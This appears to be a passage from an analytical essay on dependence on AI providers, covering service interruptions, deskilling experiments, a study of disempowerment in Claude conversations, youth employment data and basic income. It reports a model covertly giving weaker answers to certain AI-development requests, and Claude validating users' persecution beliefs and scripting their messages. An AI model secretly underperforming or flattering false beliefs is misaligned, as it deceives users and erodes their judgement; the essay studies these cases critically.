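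The failure was in the application, not in the general-purpose models that chatbots of this kind use, so being able to swap one model for another would not have kept Ed running. The district would have needed the right to take over the software and people who understood it well enough to run it.

### When users cannot tell what has happened

On Friday 17 July 2026, little more than two weeks after Fable 5 came back, subscribers could not select it and got an error message saying they needed usage credits. Banerjee, in *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged a fault and announced at 2:48 p.m. Eastern time that it had applied a fix. Some users had to restart their software to get the model back.

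Subscribers who had access to other models probably lost an afternoon at most. But the message was misleading, because Anthropic had announced in June that subscribers would soon have to buy credits for Fable 5. A subscriber who saw it could reasonably think the company had raised the price, and buy credits she did not need. The status page was the only quick way to find out that the message was a mistake.

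In its first days, according to aicentral, Fable 5 had given deliberately weaker answers when it detected certain requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers noticed within hours and objected. Within two days the company apologised and promised to tell users whenever a weaker model answered in Fable 5's place, but it kept the restriction.

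The developers who noticed the weaker answers were experts looking closely at a new release. A translator whose drafts became slightly worse would be much less likely to find out why, or to get an apology within two days.

### Measuring an interruption

Most reports of lost access record complaints. To estimate the loss itself, researchers need to know what people would have produced if they had kept access, and a block on ChatGPT in Italy gave them an early chance to find out. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its handling of Italians' personal data. The authority mainly objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored it about four weeks later after giving users more information and more control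 over their data.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) tracks the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. It compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. If output falls from 10 units to 5 in Italy and from 10 to 9 elsewhere, the method attributes a loss of 4 to the ban and treats the other 1 as a change common to all the countries.

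Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after they lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in Google searches for tools that get around internet blocks and in the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They think people lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT but soon found one. If so, the quick recovery is weak evidence of how well the developers could work without the model.

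A second study by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the result less clear. In daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. One possible explanation is that losing the model stopped beginners from accepting poor suggestions. The fall by half in the first study is therefore not a good general estimate of how much programmers need AI. Both studies also measure visible code contributions, which can rise or fall without any change in the value of the work.

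The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers now hand over far larger tasks to AI, so an interruption today could stop more of their work, though they also have more models to turn to. Programmers are unusually good at evading a block, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a benefits claimant.

Accidental outages allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because nobody chooses their timing for political reasons. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news and traded less without it. The study measures reliance well but doesn't show whether the outages hurt anyone, since investors may have traded later and a missed trade is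 not always a loss.

### What was intended in each case

The table sorts the cases by whether anyone intended the dependence, the interruption and the harm.

| Case | Dependence | Interruption | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic wanted customers, but they had only three days to become dependent | Intended: by the government for foreigners, by Anthropic for everyone else as a way to comply | Cutting off foreigners was the order's purpose; the lost work was a side effect |
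| Cursor, August to December 2026 | Cursor chose to offer OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose to supply them | Planned, then cancelled | OpenAI said it wanted to limit it; harm to a competitor may have been welcome |
| AllHere, 2024 | The district meant families to rely on Ed | Unintended | Unintended |
| Fable 5 fault, July 2026 | Anthropic wanted regular users | Unintended | Unintended |
| Italy, 2023 | Mostly habit, after four months | Intended, to protect personal data | A side effect |

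Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone set out to hurt ordinary users. How well users could prepare also depended little on whether the cutoff was deliberate. The two state orders were deliberate and the July fault was accidental, but users got no useful warning of any of them. Cursor's developers had 76 days because a contract set the notice period and OpenAI chose to use all of it. Such a clause protects people whatever the provider's motives, though it could not have bound the Commerce Department.

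How much customers lost depended more on whether they had a substitute. Fable 5's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 within minutes, and Cursor's customers could have picked Claude or Gemini. A second account with another American company would have helped in June, but might not help if an order covered several providers. A customer who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

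### Why striking failures cannot give a rate

A list of cases in which access was withdrawn can't show how likely withdrawal is, because it leaves out the organisations that kept their access. Suppose a journalist finds five serious withdrawals in three years, or about 1.7 a year. The risk for each organisation was about 0.17% a year if 1,000 organisations had comparable contracts, but about 0.0017% if 100,000 did.

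The list would also favor cases that attract press coverage. Fable 5 made the news because millions of people could have used it, and Cursor because of a dispute between two famous billionaires. When a provider closes one freelancer's account by mistake, the news doesn't cover it. Services that recover quickly also go unrecorded, which would make the average interruption look longer than it is. A list compiled in September 2026 might well have included Cursor, even though it never lost access.

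User reports have a similar weakness. At the peak of the July fault, more than 400 people reported it to the tracking site Down Detector, but most people who lose a service never report it there, and some reports come from people who have a problem with their own connection.

To estimate a usable rate of interruptions, researchers would have to choose customers before anything went wrong. They might follow 1,000 firms and 1,000 freelancers for two years and record every interruption, its length, the notice given and the income lost. Providers could supply part of this now by publishing how many accounts they close, how many owners appeal and how many get their accounts back. The translator can learn from these cases which kinds of interruption to prepare for, but until someone collects such figures, she will have to guess whether the yearly risk justifies paying for a second account.

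## Experiments and usage records: what reliance does to skill and judgement

The estimate that the translator would lose 3,600 in six weeks without a model left out any extra money she could earn by translating by hand. That amount depends on how well she still translates unaided. If she can no longer tell a good draft from a bad one, she will also struggle to judge whether another company's model would work equally well for her. Losing skill and judgement can therefore make it harder for her to leave her provider, even if it never changes its prices or terms.

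### Doctors who work without AI after using it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their four centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives their figures. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such colonoscopies in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

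A fall of six percentage points means that 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 would learn they had an adenoma. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and each period lasted only three months. The season may have affected the result, or the patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal, but the difference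 between the first and last figures disappeared after adjustment.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the tests explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the skill may come back once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also hadn't measurably benefited from AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

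### Learning a skill with AI

Someone who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), a fairly large effect. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check what an AI system has written. The likely reason is that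 the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

The trial measured what people remembered minutes after a task of at most 35 minutes, so it does not establish the effects over a career. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long since surpassed. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user.

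In the researchers' first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. That could be a sign of dependence, but people who work online for a fixed fee also have an obvious reason to finish quickly.

### Taking the assistant away without warning

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, more closely imitated a sudden loss of access. They recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments with fractions or reading questions. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already knew the answers, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. They removed the assistant after 10 to 15 minutes at most, and both groups then answered three more questions alone.

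| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, never had AI | Solved alone, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could solve three with the assistant's help. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before anyone could use the assistant, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipped questions in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

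Participants also lost nothing by giving up, since their pay did not depend on their answers. The translator, with rent to pay and a deadline, would probably try harder. But a short drop in performance could still hurt her if the model failed on the afternoon a contract was due. The experiments do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or whether months of use make it stronger.

### Ways of using AI that preserve skill

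How people use AI seems to matter a lot. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found a similar split. Their table of results distinguishes six habits.

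| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
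| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning. Still, the table is some evidence that using AI doesn't always trade skill for speed. The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed the whole task to the AI, and scored much better.

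Better evidence comes from experiments that change the assistant. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and others, in which secondary school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it. The provider's design choices can therefore affect how dependent its users become. However, a provider whose tutor withholds answers may lose customers to a rival that supplies them.

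None of this establishes how much skill people are losing in ordinary life. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can observe learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover millions of people but do not show what they have learned. A record may contain a thousand drafts that the translator requested without showing whether she could have written them herself.

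### Judgement in 1.5 million conversations

Usage records are more informative about judgement, because people often tell a chatbot what they believe and what they plan to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, which concerns how well a person sees and acts within her present situation, and not her power in society. It takes three forms:

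- **Reality distortion:** her beliefs about the world are false.
- **Value judgement distortion:** her judgements of what is good or right do not reflect her own values.
- **Action distortion:** what she does, or what someone does on her behalf, conflicts with her values.

Suppose the translator asks a model about a client who pays late. It might assure her that the client is cheating her when he is only disorganised, or tell her that she owes old clients no loyalty, although loyalty matters to her. Or it might write a furious letter that she sends and regrets. These harms threaten the authenticity of her decisions more than her competence, because she could be an excellent translator throughout.

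Severe potential for distortion was rare. Anthropic's summary of the study reports it in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each form. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with under 1% of those about software.

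In the severe cases, Claude typically agreed with people rather than inventing falsehoods. It confirmed some users' belief that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. It also told people that their partners were toxic and that they should leave, or wrote messages for them to send word for word. Users mostly asked for these judgements and messages, and seldom objected to them.

### Potential harm and actual harm

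These rates describe the potential for harm. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what she does afterwards, so the researchers rated whether a conversation could distort her beliefs, values or actions. They compare this to a doctor's influence over a patient, which could be used to do harm, though a good doctor doesn't use it that way.

They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) and of action distortion in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%). Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote said afterwards "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion, but they would have noticed it only if a user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so they think the true rates are probably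 higher.

Errors in the ratings could push the figures the other way. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings. That is a loose standard, because it accepts a rating of "severe" where a person chose "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, such mistakes would make up about half of the reported cases of severe reality distortion.

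A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. If 1,300 people have one conversation each, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means that one of them is at risk. But ten severe conversations may all come from one troubled person in a single week. The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether the severe ones came from many people or from a few who kept returning.

### Why users may approve of what harms them

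Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. That share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that did not fit their values. This drop is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. People who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

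Approval matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. *Who's in Charge?* also describes a test of a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and is used to train chatbots. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering responses were. The test therefore does not confirm the fear that this kind of training makes chatbots steadily more disempowering, but it gives no sign that the training prevents the problem.

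The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The growing share of conversations about personal subjects cannot explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The increase followed the release of two new Claude models, but was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

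Better models could produce such a rise without causing more harm. Suppose 5 of every 100 ratings concern disempowering conversations and 45 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model cuts those complaints to 15, 70 ratings remain, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%.

### A provider that studies its own product

Two of the study's four authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in finding little harm. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and so had already argued that AI could erode human influence. This gave them an interest in finding some harm.

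Only the provider holds the conversations, so outsiders could hardly have done this research and cannot check the counts. The rating instructions are public, so another provider could repeat the analysis. According to its conference page, *Who's in Charge?* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The paper includes findings that are awkward for Anthropic, so it is unlikely that the company simply suppressed bad news. Rates at other companies may differ, since their models and users differ.

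Anthropic's interpretation calls for more caution than its counts. Anthropic stresses that people gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with this without pushing them. The transcripts support that description, but a company decides how readily its model goes along. If a user asks "should I leave him?" and the model gives a verdict instead of a question about what she wants from the relationship, her request only partly explains why she relied on the model's judgement.

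### When a lost skill matters

Sharma and his co-authors argue that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They consider her disempowered only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

This is persuasive while the satellites work. But if a sailor loses the signal far from land, she can find her position only by the stars, and she needs the skill she could once safely forget. Whether losing a skill disempowers her therefore depends partly on how secure her access to the signal is, which can change even if her abilities don't.

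The translator could forget how to produce a first draft quickly, and she may not miss that skill until the model is gone. She could also forget how to recognise a mistranslation, and she would then have false beliefs about her work while the model is still running. This second loss immediately counts as disempowerment under the definition.

The definition also leaves out some of what she would lose in an interruption. If her access ended, she might understand her position perfectly, keep her values and do her best by hand, but earn half as much. She would not be situationally disempowered, because under this concept even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of his situation. The concept was designed for studying conversations, and we can infer little from a low rate of situational disempowerment about how people would manage without the service.

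### Depending on AI and depending on one provider

A person who can no longer work unaided depends on having some AI model, but not necessarily on the one she uses now. The programmers who learned little with GPT-4o could presumably have used Claude for their next task. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of several companies' polyp detectors that found only minor differences, so a hospital whose doctors had lost skill might also be able to change suppliers.

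The cost of lost skill therefore depends on whether the translator can use another model. The six-week interruption put 3,600 of her income at risk, and she kept 70% of it by using a second provider. Suppose she can also recover half of the remaining income by working unaided, and that this share falls to a quarter as her skill fades.

| What is still available | Loss if she recovers half by hand | Loss if she recovers a quarter by hand | Cost of the faded skill |
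|---|---|---|---|
| No model at all | 1,800 | 2,700 | 900 |
| A second provider's model | 540 | 810 | 270 |

With a second provider, her faded skill costs her less than a third as much. The faded skill would matter more if all providers raised their prices together or a government blocked them all, because she could not rely on her own work instead.

Other attachments tie people to a particular service. The researchers found signs of severe reliance in about 1 conversation in 2,500, including statements such as "I can't get through my day without you". Some of these users were distressed by message limits or the prospect of losing a conversation. Others, who treated the model as a partner, kept "memory files" to restore its personality in a new session. For such users, a rival's model might not be a substitute even if it gave equally good advice.

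Losing judgement can make someone dependent in both ways. The translator needs it to check her own work when no model is available and to compare drafts from different companies. Without it, she might stay with a worse provider because she cannot tell that it is worse, or move to one because its sentences sound smoother. The experiments with programmers and fractions cannot separate these effects, because participants were tested without access to any AI. Researchers could separate them by taking one company's model away from some regular users and every model away from others, then comparing how quickly each group recovered.

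## Labour data and comparison groups: income and services that others control

If the translator lost both the model and the skill to work without it, she would have to look for another job. Researchers disagree about whether AI is already making jobs harder to find, and they know even less about how many people depend on AI companies for their income.

### AI and employment so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed the payrolls of American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, up to June 2026. They call an occupation exposed if a language model could help with or take over many of its tasks. They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

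Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. The 19% reported in headlines is this gap, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more, and cut back most in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them.

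Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates are unlikely to explain all of it.

A month later, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of an effect in the government's household survey. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, since new graduates mostly look for work in summer. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting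 graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. Unemployment in 2026 did seem somewhat higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

The two results are compatible. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but took a job in a café is not working in an exposed occupation, but she is not unemployed either. The household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment among them.

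Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release and thinks remote work is more likely to blame than AI. OPB also reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

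Figures from other countries are just as mixed. Germany's ifo Institute counted 239,000 people aged 20 to 24 in full-time jobs exposed to AI, down from 279,000 in the third quarter of 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The EU agency Eurofound found that hiring in occupations where people actually use AI had slowed about as much for people aged 30 to 49 as for the young. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring rates in Canada fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. If AI were the main cause, the larger fall should have been in the second group.

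### Losing work to AI and living on AI money

Even if AI had caused the whole 19% gap, young people would not necessarily depend on AI companies for their income. A 23-year-old who cannot find work as a programmer may live on wages from a hotel job, support from her parents, or benefits funded by general taxation. The payroll data also don't show whether an employee could do her job without a model, and they exclude freelancers such as the translator.

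To measure this dependence, researchers would have to trace where each household's money comes from. Suppose half of a family's income comes from government benefits, and AI companies pay 5% of the taxes that fund those benefits. The companies supply 2.5% of the family's income. If their share of taxes rose to 60%, they would supply 30%, although the family would receive the same cheque. Researchers would also need to know whether the government could raise the money elsewhere.

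Research on freelancers comes closer to the translator's position. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 people in Nairobi who find work through online platforms, and interviewed 20 of them. These workers already rely on companies that control their access to clients. They reported stiffer competition and changes in how they did their tasks. How concerned they were about losing work depended partly on how they had adapted their skills and used AI. The sample is too small to represent freelancers in Kenya, let alone elsewhere.

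Claims that AI companies will receive a large share of everyone's income are still forecasts. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) predict that most of the gains will go to the owners of AI infrastructure, while a small group of workers earns a premium because customers want a verified human being. They acknowledge that most skilled artisans gained no such premium from industrialisation, which drove down their earnings.

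### People who already live without ordinary paid work

Few people live on AI revenue yet, but many already live without a job or on money that someone else controls. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on several such groups in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*. All four work at Google DeepMind, a major provider of the technology that might put people out of work, but they warn against both forced job loss and long-term dependence.

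The review's main contrast is between retired and unemployed people. More than 90% of American retirees in several large surveys were satisfied with their lives. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and damages health, and lost income explains only part of the harm. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen studied Danish workers who lost their jobs when plants closed. Despite Denmark's generous welfare state, these workers' risk of death was 79% higher than that of comparable workers in the first year and still 11% higher 20 years later.

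Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the contrast. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say illness, redundancy or family duties forced them to stop working. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. But the adjustments may miss some illnesses, and unhappy people may be more likely to remember their retirement as forced.

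Similarly, one study found that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off psychologically than mothers who worked for the money but would have preferred to be at home. Winners of large lottery prizes could choose freely whether to work, and 85% to 89% kept working, though in Sweden many took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

Choice cannot explain everything, though. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, they became markedly more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had not chosen to turn 65, but people no longer expected them to have a job. If AI put only some people out of work, others would probably still expect them to have a job.

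### Dependent spouses and Gulf citizens

The research on marriage concerns dependence more directly. Women with their own income were more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave satisfying ones. Having her own money therefore made little visible difference to a contented wife, but it meant she could afford to leave if the marriage went wrong.

I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown found that among Americans who divorced after the age of 50, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Many of the women had given up years of paid work to raise children, so their earning power had declined while the household was comfortable. A survey of happy couples would not have shown how much these women stood to lose in a divorce.

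Citizens of the Gulf states depend on governments funded largely by oil and gas. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees, and many young people in the Gulf have preferred to wait for a government post than take a private job. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies and tried to move citizens into private firms. Many citizens were unwilling to accept private-sector wages or lacked the right training. When people protested against the cuts, the authorities often responded with more repression.

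Each comparison leaves out something important about living on AI revenue. A dependent wife relies on one person who knows her, and family law gives her some claim to the couple's property. Someone living on AI revenue would rely on an institution that doesn't know them personally, and would have only the claims that the law created. Their dependence could grow in the same way as the wife's, though, because they too could lose their earning power during comfortable years and notice the loss only when the payments stopped.

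The Gulf states are the closest match in where the money comes from. But their citizens mostly receive it as salaries and live alongside many migrant workers who do not share their privileges. Their rulers also did not answer to voters before the oil money arrived, so dependence alone cannot explain the repression. A more basic difference is that most countries would not own the source of the revenue. Kuwait owns its oil wells, but Kenya would have to tax AI companies based mainly in the United States and China. A Kenyan living on AI revenue might therefore depend on her own government, a foreign company and a foreign government at once.

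The review measures wellbeing, and a slave with a kind master might score well on that. So high satisfaction among Gulf citizens is evidence that state jobs can be pleasant, but we can infer little from it about whether those citizens are free to criticise the state that employs them.

### Basic income and the power to refuse

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work or look for work. Chan and colleagues consider it valuable but "highly insufficient", because it would not replace the standing and structure that work provides, and they add that it could create dependence of its own. They infer this danger mainly from dependent spouses and Gulf citizens, and do not discuss trials of basic income. Trials would not have settled whether a basic income creates such dependence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to fund one that gave 1,000 Americans $1,000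 a month for three years. The recipients knew from the start that the payments would end, so few would have arranged their whole lives around them.

Political philosophers have defended basic income as a protection against dependence. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), Karl Widerquist argues, much as the labour republicans did, that people without property have to work for someone who has it, because the law stops them from using land and other resources to support themselves. An income large enough to live on would give them what he calls the power to say no. It has to be unconditional, because if an official could stop it when they refused a job, they would again have to work for someone else. Pettit, in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007), similarly argues that a secure income would protect people from domination by employers and others they would otherwise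 depend on.

The argument applies to AI providers too. Suppose the translator's provider demands the right to use her clients' confidential texts, and she can reject the new terms only by giving up the model. Without it, she would earn 600 a month in the short run, but her rent and food cost 1,400. With a basic income of 1,000 she would have 1,600 and could afford to refuse. With a basic income of 500 she would have 1,100, and would probably have to accept the terms after a few months.

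One objection is that she would now depend on whoever funds the basic income. If taxes on her provider paid for 70% of it and the provider moved abroad, her payment could drop from 1,000 to 300, leaving her with 900 in total. Her ability to refuse the provider's terms would have depended on the provider's taxes. If the provider paid for only 10%, its departure would leave her with 1,500, which is still enough.

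But paying for something does not always bring control over it. Workers' taxes fund state pensions in many countries, yet no worker can stop a pensioner's cheque. Likewise, a provider that owes taxes by law cannot single out the translator and stop her payments, though it may still threaten to leave unless the government changes the law for everybody. How serious the objection is therefore depends on who can stop the payments and whose payments they can stop.

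| Source of the payment | Who can stop it for everyone | Who can stop it for one person | What a recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entitlement, funded by taxes | The legislature, by changing the law; a large taxpayer may influence it | Officials, but only if the law allows it or they misapply it | Appeal to a court; vote |
| Publicly owned fund | The legislature or the fund's managers, depending on its rules | Usually nobody, if every citizen has an equal right to a share | Vote; sue if the law guarantees a payment |
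| A company's voluntary payment | The company's board | The company | Complain, or rely on other income |

Public ownership does not guarantee the payment. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and each resident received $1,022. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017 because the state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, which they could not have done to the board of an oil company.

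A fund can also make a country less dependent on AI companies if it invests widely. If it held only AI shares, dividends would fall whenever those companies did badly, and the government would have a strong reason to treat them leniently. Norway avoids a similar problem by investing its oil money abroad in thousands of companies.

A company's promise is the weakest of the three arrangements, even if the company is generous. The company could strengthen it by signing a contract that lets recipients sue for missed payments, or by handing the money irrevocably to an independent trust. Either step would give up the company's power to stop paying at will, which is what makes the promise unreliable.

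These arrangements do little for people who have lost their political influence and, like the workers in the earlier wage-share example, cannot strike to defend their payments. Even a legal entitlement depends on courts and elections to protect it.

### When every employer uses the same screener

With a secure income, the translator could turn down a bad job, but she could not make an employer consider her for a good one. Many large employers use software to sort applications before a person reads them. If they all use the same software, it can make the same mistake about an applicant at each of them.

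In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman start from the view that an arbitrary decision is usually not a serious wrong in itself. An employer who rejects someone for a silly reason, such as the layout of her CV, mostly harms his own business, and she can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses software that applies the same arbitrary rule, she is shut out of a large part of working life for no good reason. She may not belong to a group that discrimination law protects, since the software may have misread an unusual career. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such systems, so that the same people are not always rejected.

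Suppose that 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and that each employer's screener wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the screeners make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, so on average one person is rejected by all five. If the screeners are identical, they all reject the same 10,000 people.

Both systems make 50,000 wrongful rejections in total, so an auditor who tested each screener separately would see no difference. Independent screeners wrongly reject about 41% of applicants at least once, instead of 10%, but nearly all of those applicants still have a chance at another employer.

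Real screeners fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. Suppose that one applicant in ten has an unusual CV, and that each screener wrongly rejects 55% of these people and 5% of the rest. Each screener's overall error rate is still 10%. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, about 0.5% of applicants are now wrongly rejected by all five, or 500 people instead of one. Buying software from different companies therefore helps less if all the products tend to misjudge the same people. Human recruiters can share a prejudice too, so removing the software would not necessarily solve the problem.

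Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divided how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen if errors were independent. The five identical screeners would score 10,000, and the screeners that make more errors on unusual CVs would score about 500. In tests on standard datasets, training systems on the same data reliably concentrated failures on the same people. Building systems on the same general-purpose model gave mixed results, depending on how developers had adapted the model.

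In a later study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Bommasani and others examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. The systems failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, and improvements to one system rarely helped the people whom all the others failed. Some of these inputs, such as a blurred photograph, may have been hard to classify. The researchers did not follow real job seekers, so their results don't show how many people are shut out of employment by shared software.

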